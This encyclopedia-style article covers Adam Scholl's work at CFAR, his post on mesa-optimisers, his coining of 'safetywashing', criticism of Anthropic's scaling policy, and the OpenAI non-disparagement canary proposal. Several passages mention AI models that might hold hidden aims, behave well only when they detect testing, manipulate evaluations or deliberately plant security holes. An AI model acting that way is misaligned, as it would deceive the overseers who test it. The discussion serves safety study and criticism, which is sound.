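# Adam Scholl: work at the Center for Applied Rationality and writing on AI companies

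## Career at CFAR and first writing on AI

Adam Scholl writes about the risks of artificial intelligence. He taught and ran special projects at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. His best-known contributions are a satire of AI companies' scaling policies, the term "safetywashing", and a 2024 proposal for finding out which former OpenAI employees had signed away the right to criticise the company.

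Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch founded CFAR in 2012, according to *Center for Applied Rationality*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. CFAR teaches techniques for forming accurate beliefs and acting effectively on goals. In *Developing clear thinking for the sake of humanity’s future*, CFAR staff describe the main workshop as a four-and-a-half-day immersive retreat, with classes on handling disagreement and getting things done. From 2018, much of CFAR's work concerned AI. It ran workshops with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe.

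Most of Scholl's writing appears on LessWrong, a public forum on rationality and AI risk. Its sister site, the Alignment Forum, hosts technical work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend. A post can appear on both, with a separate voting score ("karma") on each.

### Instructor and Special Projects

CFAR lists Scholl on its staff page as Instructor & Special Projects and mentions earlier work in politics, journalism and startups, without giving employers or years. The rest of the entry is a list of interests, including slime mold, metaethics, logical empiricism and Weddell seals.

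No public record gives the date Scholl joined CFAR. The earliest dated mention of him there is in a CFAR newsletter of August 2018, which credited him, Luke Raskopf and Adom Hartell with leading a few months of renovation at CFAR's new permanent venue in Bodega Bay, on the coast north of San Francisco. The index of posts in LessWrong's *Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR)* lists him as the author of a progress report dated 19 December 2019.

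CFAR (2019) published that report at the start of a fundraiser. About a third of staff time was going to AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), the workshops with MIRI that recruited and trained programmers for technical alignment research. Twelve AIRCS graduates had since taken jobs or internships in the field, and Scholl thought the workshops had played some real causal role in nine of those cases. He also counted 66 technical alignment researchers at five organisations, including MIRI and the alignment teams of OpenAI and DeepMind. Of these, 38 had attended some kind of workshop, and the workshops seemed to have helped lead at least 15 of them into their careers.

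These are CFAR's own figures from a fundraising season. Their main weakness, which Scholl himself pointed out, is that neither staff nor participants were good at estimating what would have happened without CFAR. He added that the benefits had gone disproportionately to MIRI, so readers who thought little of MIRI's research should rate CFAR lower.

He said CFAR had been "really quite bad" at explaining its goals, even internally, and he suspected its name made matters worse by suggesting a mission to make the whole population more rational. CFAR actually aimed to spread particular habits of reasoning among a particular set of people. Of the 13 long-term employees who had left, five gave burnout as a substantial reason. One remedy under discussion was three-month sprints with a month's sabbatical between them. When a reader suggested hiring more operations staff for events, a former employee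 who had also left fairly burnt out replied that operations capacity had little to do with the burnout.

### Answering for CFAR

On the day the progress report appeared, Salamon opened a public question session on LessWrong, CFAR's *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA* (2019), and named Scholl among the staff who would answer. They spoke for themselves and could disagree with one another.

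Ben Pace, a LessWrong writer, asked the question that drew the most interest. He worried that CFAR had in some ways given up on the goals of science. Its staff explored odd practices and perhaps learned a good deal from them, but they wrote down little that others could check or build on. One answer, which Pace's follow-up credits to "Adam", was that CFAR's job was less to do science than to help produce scientists. Scholl argued that anyone who wants to improve a culture has reason to explore its blind spots, and that this exploration will often look foreign to people in that culture.

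His example came from the AIRCS workshops, where engineers kept asking him whether a sentence like "x is good" could mean anything. He would point to a nearby tree. The word "tree" can refer to a member of an evolutionary category, the object in front of the speaker, or an arrangement of particles, and people use it without trouble as long as they keep track of which they mean. Someone who asks whether the tree is strong has to decide whether they mean how likely it is to fall over or how strong its molecular bonds are. The word "good" needs the same care, because it can mean good by society's standards, by one's present preferences, or by the preferences one would reach after more thought. He admitted that a class on this would look like philosophy and make some engineers nervous, but he didn't want to turn them into philosophers, and he considered academic philosophy an unusually unproductive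 field.

Scholl then used the same reasoning to defend the time CFAR had spent on a more contentious practice called "circling", a group exercise in which people report what they feel and what they think the others feel. He said CFAR did this because many promising people were bad at sensing what was going on in someone else's mind. This could hamper collaboration, since researchers often cannot yet put their early hunches into words. He conceded that CFAR had for a while employed a few people who seemed to want circling for its own sake, and that onlookers were right to worry about how some of them talked about it.

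The defence gave a reason to look for a missing skill among outsiders, but it did not show that they had the skill. When the LessWrong user Said Achmiz pressed him on what made circlers specialists, Scholl said his impression was that many of them had become very good at it, and he was asked in reply for data beyond impressions. Pace found the answer helpful but not sufficient. He thought staff could pursue work they could not justify to others for perhaps five years, but then had to come back with explicit models. He still wanted donors to fund CFAR.

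In *All of Adam_Scholl's Comments + Replies*, Scholl wrote that social ties were one of the main things CFAR was trying to produce. He was replying to an EA Forum commenter with the username Buck, who had described the ties as incidental. Scholl said that social ties were 90% of the reason for holding alumni reunions, 60% of the reason for training instructors and mentors, 30% for the main workshops and 15% for the AIRCS workshops, though he warned that colleagues might quibble with these figures. Buck replied that "incidental" had not meant unintentional.

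The ordering is plausible because the programmes had different purposes. In its August 2019 newsletter, CFAR (2019) invited alumni to a reunion to meet friends and make plans, whereas AIRCS was specifically meant for recruiting. The estimates also fit Scholl's guess in the progress report that something like half of CFAR's total impact came from effects other than career changes, such as community-building.

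On 25 February 2020, Scholl asked LessWrong readers, *At what point should CFAR stop holding workshops due to COVID-19?* One early respondent saw very little danger for the time being. At the beginning of March, according to CFAR's *December Newsletter*, staff cancelled all in-person workshops for the rest of the year, including one due to start within a week. They then declared a "workshop sabbatical", which ended around September.

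During those months, someone on the EA Forum asked *How is it going with CFAR?* Scholl answered that staff were on sabbatical, and had meant to set aside a couple of months for one that year anyway. They were reading, learning and trying to improve in ways that the usual workshop schedule left no time for. Next they might run online workshops, mentor people by video or help other organisations, but they had not decided which.

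### The Botvinick post

In August 2020, during the sabbatical, Scholl posted notes on the work of Matt Botvinick, then director of neuroscience research at the AI company DeepMind. Scholl drew on an interview with Botvinick and a 2018 paper by Wang and colleagues from the same group.

The experiments used reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the network's weights after each attempt so that actions that earned a reward become more likely. The weights are numbers that set how strongly the network's units affect one another. The network was recurrent, meaning that activity in its units carries over from one moment to the next and serves as a short-term memory. Botvinick's group trained it on a series of related tasks and then froze the weights. The network still improved with practice on each new task. Since the weights were fixed, the improvement had to come from the changing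 activity inside the network. The researchers concluded that one learning algorithm had given rise to another, and that this requires only a system with memory, reinforcement learning to train its weights, and a series of similar tasks.

A game with two levers (a "two-armed bandit") shows how a system can learn with frozen weights. Suppose a coin toss before each game decides which lever is the good one. Say the good lever pays out on 80% of pulls and the bad one on 20%. The player doesn't know which is which at the start, so the left lever has a 0.5 probability of being good.

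The player pulls left and wins. A win is four times as likely on a good lever as on a bad one (0.8 against 0.2), so the odds that left is good move from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 0.8. The expected payout on the left is now 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, against 0.32 on the right. The player pulls left again and loses, which divides the odds by four, back to 1:1. A third pull on the left also loses, so the odds fall to 1:4 and the player should switch to the right.

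The player only needs to remember a tally, *d*, which is the number of results that favour the left lever minus the number that favour the right. The probability that left is good is 4^*d* / (4^*d* + 1). A player who ignores past results wins half the time throughout the game. One who follows the tally wins on average 50% of first pulls, 68% of second and third pulls and about 74% of fourth pulls, and approaches 80% as the game goes on. A recurrent network can hold the tally in its activity. Its weights contain the rule for updating the tally, and they stay the same from one game to the next.

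Wang and colleagues ran a harder version, in which the payout odds went through stable and volatile periods. People learn faster from each result when the odds are volatile, and so did the network, even though its weights were fixed. Its learning rate ended up far from that of the algorithm that had trained it. The researchers proposed that the brain works similarly. In their theory, the dopamine system, which signals whether a reward was better or worse than expected, trains the prefrontal cortex, which becomes a second learning system. They cited recordings from monkeys that chose between images for sips of juice. Neurons in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex seemed to compute the value of each option from past choices and rewards, and the researchers found units in their network that did much the same.

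Scholl was interested in what this might mean for AI risk. Training is a form of optimisation that searches for a system that scores well. The worry is that the resulting system might run its own optimisation process, directed at some other goal. Alignment researchers call such a system a mesa-optimiser, and a mismatch between its goal and the goal of training an inner alignment failure. Scholl read the Botvinick work as a fairly clear example of a mesa-optimiser, and as tentative evidence that training tends strongly to produce them. He wrote that it alarmed him. He also wondered why, if brains contain one optimiser that trained another, the two so rarely come into conflict that ends in something as disastrous as the death of the organism. He thought the answer might be a trick that would not carry over to more powerful systems, but that it might also teach safety researchers something.

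### Rohin Shah's objection

Editors chose the post for promotion on LessWrong, and for a time it had the highest score of any post on the Alignment Forum. That success troubled Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, because he considered the result "extremely basic RL theory" (RL is reinforcement learning). If the player cannot see which lever is good, the best strategy must depend on what has happened so far, and reinforcement learning tends to find good strategies. Anyone who knew those two facts would have predicted the result, he argued, so it should not have changed their mind about anything.

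Shah also argued that many people take a mesa-optimiser to be a network whose weights encode a search that considers possible actions, evaluates them and picks the best. Good behaviour does not reveal whether a network is doing such a search. For example, a system can play the lever game well by keeping a running tally, which involves no search. If "mesa-optimiser" only means a system that learns while it runs, Shah could not imagine an intelligent system trained by reinforcement learning that was not one, so the experiment showed nothing new under that definition either.

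Scholl began his reply, "I don't work in ML [machine learning], or do safety research", and said he might have misunderstood the system or what counted as normal. He then set out Shah's position in four claims and asked whether he had it right, to avoid writing a long rebuttal of a view that nobody held. Shah apologised for the confrontational tone, said his criticism was meant for the community and not for Scholl, and accepted more of the post than his first comment had suggested. He agreed that it was reasonable to say the network had given rise to a separate learning algorithm, and that the learning took place in the network's activity.

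In his longer answer, Scholl first asked why the result had surprised the researchers and seemed novel to them if it followed from a textbook. Shah had guessed that they might not know AI well, but Scholl checked their publications and found that all but one had already co-authored machine-learning papers. He cited an OpenAI paper that described similar systems in similar language, including one that navigated mazes. He could not see how a system could find a maze's exit quickly and reliably without doing something that deserved to be called searching. He also pointed to an experiment meant to test whether the inner learner planned by looking ahead, which seemed to show that it did.

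His last argument drew on the human brain, because humans are the only highly capable general learners anyone can examine. If Wang and colleagues were right that one learner in the brain had produced another, and if the prefrontal cortex carries out searches, then future AI systems might well develop the same arrangement, whatever this network was doing internally.

Shah had the stronger argument on the point that had made the post popular. Theory predicts that a network can keep learning while its weights are frozen, and such learning does not show that the network contains a search. Evan Hubinger, a co-author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, the 2019 paper that introduced the term mesa-optimiser, agreed that the result was no new evidence, though he had upvoted the post. Scholl added a note to the post saying that both men disagreed with him, and the editor who had promoted it withdrew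 most of the endorsement. The look-ahead experiment is harder to dismiss, because planning ahead is a kind of search, but it too relied on the network's behaviour, so Shah's doubt about inferring mechanism from behaviour still applies. The argument from the brain avoids that doubt only by relying on a theory of the prefrontal cortex that was still a proposal. Scholl did point out an apparent tension in Hubinger's position. *Risks from Learned Optimization* had called this line of work the closest that existing research had come to producing mesa-optimisers, and Scholl thought the nearest known example of a problem should surely reveal something about it.

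His other comments from this period show the same interest in the brain. Commenting on a series of posts about the neocortex, Scholl wrote that they were among those he had most looked forward to that year. He also asked a long list of questions, ending with whether some of the research should stay unpublished. He saw AI safety and capabilities as being in something of a race, and feared that a successful theory of the neocortex might bring powerful AI sooner.

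### Since CFAR

CFAR now lists Scholl among its staff alumni. He was still writing as a member of staff during the 2020 sabbatical, and there is no public date for his departure. The organisation went quiet for about five years, then announced two pilot workshops, in California and near Austin, Texas. It also asked people to call it "A Center for Applied Rationality", to avoid implying that it was the only one.

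Neither the staff page nor Scholl's forum profiles name a later employer, and no dated biography or grant record is known that does. His comments, listed in *All of Adam Scholl's Comments + Replies*, continue into 2025. In some he recommends books on how scientists arrive at new concepts, an interest that fits with his years of trying to help create scientists. He also shows less faith in neuroscience than he had in 2020. He wrote that learning how neurons encode information had not helped him predict his girlfriend, and that for similar reasons he doubted that studying AI systems at the level of machine learning would reveal whether a powerful one was working against its makers. Many of his other comments are about the conduct of AI companies.

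## Safetywashing and the criticism of scaling policies

### A word for misleading safety claims

Scholl's first widely read criticism of AI companies was *Safetywashing*, a short LessWrong post from July 2022. It begins with Chevron, an oil company that owns a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California. Scholl wrote that Chevron spends little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements that present it as evidence that the company cares for the environment. Environmentalists call it greenwashing when a company misleadingly portrays itself or its products as greener than they are. Scholl took the figures from a book that seemed hostile to Chevron and said in a footnote that they might be misleading, though he had confirmed that the preserve and the advertisements exist.

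He expected the same thing to happen in AI alignment. The field was attracting more money, attention and people every year, so the rewards for appearing to help with alignment were growing, whether or not the help was real. He thought some people were already responding to those rewards. He proposed the name "safetywashing" because a good name would make the practice easier to notice and therefore easier to avoid.

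Scholl's example of hotel signs that discourage guests from having their towels washed shows how broad the definition is. He guessed that these signs do slightly more good than harm, and he was sure that some of the people who put them up earnestly care. The definition can still apply, because a sign that saves a little water can also persuade guests that a wasteful hotel is green. Scholl also suspected that hotels would care less about water if their utility bills were lower, and that Chevron would care less about butterflies if environmental rules cost it less. Those suspicions are about motive, which the definition does not mention. A hotel that saves water only to cut its bills does not mislead anyone if it claims credit only for saving water.

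His AI example is harder to judge than his Chevron example because it depends on a forecast about a technology that did not yet exist. Anyone with Chevron's accounts could compare its spending on butterflies with its spending on advertisements. The AI example concerned a newly launched company, which he did not name, that planned to train AI models to use every API in the world (an API is an interface through which one program gives instructions to another). The company called this the "safest path to general intelligence". As Scholl understood the argument, the work would gather feedback about what people want. People also often want AI systems to act in the physical world, which is easier for a system that can operate every API. Scholl guessed that the project would do more to harm safety than to help it, but said he had spoken to nobody at the company and knew its plans only from its website.

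### Replies and later use

Scholl probably did not coin the word "safetywashing", though he can claim credit for defining it and spreading it among people who worry about AI risk. One reader had heard it often while working on AI ethics in 2018, mostly on Twitter and perhaps Slack. Scholl replied that he had searched LessWrong and Google before writing and had not found much, but that the word was "a fairly natural riff". In January 2023 someone published a similar post on the EA Forum and discovered Scholl's only after drafting it.

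Some readers applied the term "safetywashing" to themselves. One had left a well-paid job to become a trainee working on AI policy in the European Parliament. This reader had been looking for work that resembled a contribution to AI safety, with only a vague idea of how it would lead to safe AI. They found that most people they spoke to in the field were making similar mistakes. Scholl's definition can cover such cases, since people can mislead others without meaning to.

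Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, offered as a remedy the "x-risk sheet", a questionnaire he had introduced for researchers to include in any paper they say reduces existential risk from AI. A critic answered that researchers could find some abstract way in which almost any AI paper might help. The critic's example was a sheet that Hendrycks's group had attached to a paper on forecasting. The critic had spent about two years building a forecasting platform and had stopped because the work didn't seem to matter for alignment. The critic feared that if the sheets became common, they would increase safetywashing, because researchers with nothing to say about safety would feel pressure to say something.

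An employee of Hendrycks replied that a written claim at least gives critics something fixed to attack, while a spoken one can change with the audience. The employee wanted the sheets only for papers that seek safety funding or claim to be about safety. That would remove much of the pressure on everyone else, but the sheets would still be useless unless reviewers challenged their contents.

Someone replying to the EA Forum post raised a deeper objection. A company's carbon emissions can be measured, but nobody agrees on what adequate AI safety looks like. A researcher who finds the arguments that AI might cause human extinction flimsy could work instead on preventing harm from existing systems. That work makes AI safer, yet a colleague who fears extinction could accuse the researcher of safetywashing. The objector worried that the word would be used to attack anyone with a different approach,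 and the post's author agreed that this was a good point. The objection is a serious problem for Scholl's API example, but it matters less when a company misdescribes something that outsiders could check, such as how much power its safety team has.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, a paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, used the word for cases in which a gain in general ability passes for a gain in safety. To detect such cases, they put the results of 26 chat models on 12 standard ability tests on the same scale. They then computed a weighted sum of each model's results, using the weights that spread the models as widely as possible. This single score captured 70.8% of the variation among the models. They compared the models' ranking on this score with their rankings on various safety tests. A correlation of 100% means that two rankings are identical, and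 −100% means that one is the reverse of the other.

The correlation was 82.2% for a test of ethical knowledge and 81.2% for TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat common misconceptions. A company could improve its results on either simply by training a more capable model. For sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's opinions back, however, the correlation was −66.8%, so the more capable models did worse. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests largely measured ability.

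This makes one kind of safetywashing easier to detect, but a high correlation does not make a property unimportant. A model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better in that respect even if the improvement came from more computing power. The method also cannot assess a company's promises.

The paper does not credit Scholl in its references or acknowledgements. Hendrycks, who contributed the idea for the paper, had taken part in the discussion under Scholl's post two years earlier, but the word was already in use elsewhere, so this does not establish where he got it. The paper gives three causes of safetywashing, and two of them, public relations and grant applications, are examples of the rewards Scholl had described.

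People have continued to cite the original *Safetywashing* post, including in *Ethical Design Patterns* (September 2025) and *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* (March 2026). One reader reported using the word at least every week or two for a year, without knowing whether it came from Scholl. Both definitions are now in use. When LessWrong users argued over whether Anthropic's fellowship programme for safety researchers was safetywashing, one of them set out both definitions and said the programme met neither.

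### How a responsible scaling policy works

By 2024 Scholl had turned to writing about a more formal kind of safety claim, the responsible scaling policy (RSP), in which a company publishes the precautions it will take if its models have certain dangerous abilities. Anthropic issued its first RSP in September 2023. It sorted models and precautions into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* describes as inspired by laboratory biosafety levels. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the central promise was that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate precautions in place before reaching the next level.

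The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. It names four thresholds. Two concern help with chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for new ones. The third concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly sabotage their work in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. The fourth concerns the automation of research, above all AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts this threshold as crossed if the company sees or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation, with further acceleration likely. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if effective scale normally grew 9-fold in a year, it would now grow 81-fold.

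For each threshold, Anthropic separately lists what it plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. For automated research, its own plans include logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for threats. Its recommendation for the industry is more demanding: developers should make a strong argument that their models have not acquired dangerous goals in training, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own.

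Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, explaining whether their benefits justify their risks. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. Outside reviewers must examine a report if it covers a model past the automation threshold and the public version omits important information. The company also keeps a roadmap of public safety goals, which it does not consider "hard commitments". One goal was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) at least as good as the combined efforts of outsiders in its reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met this goal in October, ahead of its January 2027 target.

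### "OMMC Announces RIP"

Scholl (2024) published *OMMC Announces RIP*, an April Fools' Day satire, on LessWrong while the first version of the policy was in force. He wrote it with aysja, a LessWrong user who has also written detailed criticisms of Anthropic's policy. It is a mock press release from the Omnicide Machine Manufacturing Corporation, which makes machines that could kill everyone and says it is working "tirelessly to ensure an omnicide-free future".

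The corporation's "Responsible Increase Policy" grades its products by Omnicidal Ability Level, a parody of the safety levels that Anthropic borrowed from biosafety. The corporation draws instead on gain-of-function research, in which virologists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. The corporation later announces a partnership with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, whose staff supposedly know from experience how easy it is to underestimate such work. The joke assumes that COVID-19 escaped from the institute, which nobody has proved.

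Each time an update makes the product more lethal, the corporation will pause "for some amount of time" and then make its policies "in some sense" more cautious. The targets are Anthropic's promise to pause and its practice of writing the rules as it went along. In 2023 the company promised to define the warning signs for the next safety level before training models at the current one. It dropped that promise in March 2025, explaining in its change log that dangerous abilities do not naturally arrive in separate levels. When a journalist suggested that the policy could change at any time, a spokesperson disagreed and pointed to the company's defined process for making changes, according to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the EA Forum. In aysja's view, the word "commitment" means less when a company can revise its commitments as it sees fit.

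Scholl and aysja also mock confidence in safety margins. The corporation must build machines that are "fairly" omnicidal, so that it can study them, but never "quite" omnicidal. It trusts its standards to keep it just short of disaster, even though new abilities appear suddenly and nobody knows why. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and the danger threshold, and for new tests whenever effective computing power had grown fourfold. If the estimates were right, a model that had just passed could grow fourfold and still be below the threshold at its next test. In October 2024, six months after the joke was published, Anthropic replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates because the science of testing was not mature enough to say how large the buffer should be.

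The corporation's "Sweet Lesson" is that people can build very powerful machines without understanding them. The name plays on the "Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that methods able to use ever more computing power tend to overtake cleverer ones. Other jokes mock arguments common at AI companies more than they mock any policy clause. The corporation says it needs access to the most advanced omnicide machines to do its safety research, and it fears that too much caution would let "someone who isn't us" build one first. Anthropic now makes both arguments, more soberly, when it explains why it will not promise to pause alone.

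The satire works best against vague promises and unsupported confidence. It is less fair to the industry as a whole, because an omnicide machine can only kill everyone, so no safety policy could make it worth building. The companies argue that AI's benefits can exceed its risks. Readers who already see advanced AI as close to a doomsday device will find the comparison apt, but others will think it assumes its conclusion.

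A reader who worked at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found the post too serious for April Fools' Day and not very funny, and got little from its commentary. The reader admitted they might be biased, since most people around them at METR believed in RSPs. Another reader replied in character, asking whether anyone could point to a single omnicidal machine that had ever been built.

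### Objections without the jokes

Scholl complained in an EA Forum comment that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, liked RSPs partly because they barely constrain scaling, the training of ever larger and more capable models. As evidence he quoted an interview in which Amodei said that such a plan "doesn't slow you down except where it's absolutely necessary". The quotation supports Scholl's description, but a policy that slows a company only when there is danger would be a good one if the company's tests could reliably detect that danger.

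Scholl doubted that it could. As he understood it, Anthropic looked for threats mostly by red-teaming, which means asking a model to do dangerous things to see whether it can. He argued that nobody understands the models well enough to check for the properties that cause concern, so red-teamers have to look for something else. aysja gave the example of a model that writes code with a security hole. The model's behaviour alone may not show whether it did so on purpose or by mistake.

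The objection is weaker for knowledge of bioweapons, which testers can measure by asking a model questions and counting the right answers. Anthropic did this, with a warning line at 27 out of 33. aysja welcomed such figures and asked why the policy itself didn't include them. Hidden aims are much harder to test for, because a model that had them might behave well whenever it detected a test. Anthropic now concedes much of this, saying that AI may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate testing, and that once research is automated, much of the key evidence about safety may be suspect.

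Scholl made the red-teaming argument to defend an earlier comment that reduced Anthropic's whole policy to one unflattering sentence. Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, thought the sentence was unfair to Anthropic and included speculation about its staff's psychology, but had "some kind of grain of truth". Another user, Joseph Miller, called it an obvious straw man but thought the underlying point was basically correct. Scholl conceded that the summary had probably been rude or a mistake, but still held that it was fair. Raemon chose not to continue the argument there, so the point about testing went unanswered in that exchange.

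Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, answered Scholl on regulation. In 2025 Scholl asked when would be a good time to write safety rules into law. He doubted that a law modelled on responsible scaling policies would help, but he saw a tension between the idea that it was too soon for regulation and Anthropic's efforts to automate AI research as fast as possible. He noted that Amodei expected systems at the fourth safety level between 2025 and 2028.

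Hatfield-Dodds replied that asking "when" made little sense without asking "what". He had publicly supported SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, as had many of his colleagues. Given the state of the science, he favoured laws that set general frameworks or made companies liable for harm, and tended to oppose laws that prescribed exact tests. This answers the charge that he simply wanted to wait, but not Scholl's doubt about RSPs as a model for law. If the science cannot yet support exact tests in a law, it is also fair to ask how far anyone can rely on the tests in a company's own policy.

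### Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its scaling policy with version 3.0. Anthropic writes that under earlier versions it had committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. It now says of its recommendations for the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that the danger to society depends on every developer. If one company paused while others continued without strong precautions, in its view, the least careful developers would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

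Anthropic still promises to delay development in two cases. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model past the automation threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. That promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and Anthropic's precautions fall short of theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race against careless rivals, where Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing".

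Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change from inside Anthropic, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned all along that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. That is a fair reply to anyone who claims the original promise was unconditional. It also supports aysja's reading of the older policy. Before the change, aysja had quoted a clause that let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a competitor raced ahead without equivalent ones, and had predicted that the company would pause only under narrow conditions.

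In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz listed a promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous among the commitments Anthropic had abandoned. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, said he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy, and asked people to remember that he had been right to call it empty. In the LessWrong discussion of Mowshowitz's post, a reader asked where Yudkowsky had said so in advance. Scholl and aysja had stated their doubts publicly almost two years before the change, including a joke about the argument Anthropic later used to justify it.

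Scholl's criticism came early, but that does not settle whether Anthropic was wrong. If a pause by one company would only hand the lead to a more reckless one, dropping the promise could be the safer choice. Scholl acknowledged a similar possibility in a comment objecting to calling AI developers "responsible" and "reasonable". He accepted that if the risk could not be reduced by much, the best option might be to limit the damage at the margins, but he did not think that was the actual situation. There is no known comment from him on the 2026 version.

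In October 2026 Anthropic returned to the question of speed, saying that policies against deploying dangerous models might also need to address the pace of development. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans to produce a policy framework on the subject by that date.

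## The proposal to reveal who was bound by OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements

### What OpenAI asked departing staff to sign

Outsiders depend heavily on people who have worked at an AI company to learn whether it keeps its safety promises. In May 2024, the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) reported that OpenAI had been pressing such people into silence. OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former employees from ever criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed.

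OpenAI's leverage over employees came from their equity. At a startup, much of an employee's pay comes as an ownership stake that "vests" once they have worked there long enough, and people usually treat vested equity as money already earned. Under OpenAI's terms, anyone who refused to sign the agreement, or signed and later broke it, could lose all their vested equity, probably worth millions. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned after losing confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, did not sign and said publicly that this had meant giving up a great deal of money. OpenAI responded that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for the provision the next day and said he had not known about it.

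On 22 May, Vox published documents that complicated the apology. Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that held the equity. Those papers allowed the company to cancel former employees' stakes or stop them from selling. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a letter giving departing employees 60 days to sign a release or lose their equity. Altman may have signed without reading every clause, but OpenAI's staff were still using the terms to pressure people that spring. In two cases, the exit paperwork expired after only seven days. When one departing employee asked for two more weeks, a representative warned that failing to sign "could impact your equity".

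When another former employee refused to sign and sought legal advice, OpenAI changed its threat. It told him he would be excluded from future tender offers, the occasional events at which people can sell shares in a private company. He would keep his equity but might never be able to sell it. OpenAI could therefore say truthfully that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, while still making that equity's value depend on signing the agreement.

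OpenAI then said it would drop the clause from its standard paperwork and release former employees from it, except those whom the company had also agreed not to criticise. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), OpenAI wrote to former staff on 23 May and was releasing "a majority" of them.

### The canary proposal

A week later, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (aysja, 2024) proposed a way to find out who was still bound by a non-disparagement agreement. An audio edition credits only aysja, who had written the omnicide satire with Scholl, but the text uses "we" throughout, and Scholl argued for the proposal in the comments.

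The post argues that the agreement's secrecy made the silence of former OpenAI staff hard to interpret. People who had signed could not say so, and outsiders could not tell whether former staff were silent because of the contract or because they had little to complain about. Working from an incomplete list of former staff, the post estimates that more than 500 people may have signed. This is a guess based on employment histories and the pressure OpenAI applied, made without knowing who had signed. Only three people had publicly reported being released from the agreement when the post appeared, a figure later raised to five.

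They were most worried about the jobs some of these people took next. They counted at least 12 former employees working on AI policy and six on safety evaluations, some in senior posts at the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes. They argued that the public could hardly trust someone to evaluate or regulate AI if that person had a legal duty not to criticise one of the leading companies. They asked everyone who was free of the agreement to say so in a comment or an email, and promised to update a public spreadsheet.

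The name "non-disparagement canary" comes from the warrant canary. When the US National Security Agency orders a telecommunications company to hand over customer data, it typically forbids the company to reveal the order. Some companies therefore post a notice that they have never received such an order. If one arrives, they take the notice down, so the public can infer that they received it.

Former OpenAI employees had posted no such notice before they signed, so they had none to take down. The proposal instead relies on people who are free to speak. One commenter gave the example of three former employees, Bob, Joe and Alice. If OpenAI has released Bob and Joe but not Alice, her silence becomes more conspicuous once they announce their release.

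For a hypothetical example, suppose an onlooker thinks there is a 1/2 chance that Alice is still under the agreement. Suppose also that she stays silent if she is bound and speaks up with probability *s* if she is free. Her silence then raises the probability that she is bound from 1/2 to 1/(2 − *s*). When free people almost never speak up, *s* is close to zero and the onlooker learns almost nothing from her silence.

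An onlooker who doesn't know *s* and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely would start with an average of 0.5. Given Alice's silence, the probability that she is bound would then rise to 67%. Bob's and Joe's statements are evidence that free people do speak, so they raise the average to 0.75 and the probability for Alice to 80%.

The same statements can also suggest that Alice was released, because a company that released Bob and Joe may have released everyone. Suppose the statements lower the onlooker's estimate of the probability that Alice is still bound from 50% to 25%. Her silence then raises it to only 57%, less than the 67% it would have reached if Bob and Joe had said nothing. The canary is therefore most informative if OpenAI released some people but not others, and least informative if it released nearly everyone and few of them said so.

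A reader who liked the idea doubted that it had as strong a legal basis as a warrant canary. The usual argument for warrant canaries is that the US government has much less power to compel speech, especially false speech, than to forbid it, but a private contract may be able to require speech. The reader found it hard to imagine OpenAI suing someone for failing to volunteer a lie, but warned that companies could write future agreements with canaries in mind.

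### Objections to the reading of the contract

Jacob Hilton, a former employee who said he had been subject to one of the agreements until recently, thought the proposal misinterpreted it. The proposal said the agreement prohibited any action that might make OpenAI less valuable, which would include supporting many kinds of regulation. Hilton asked which part of the contract said that.

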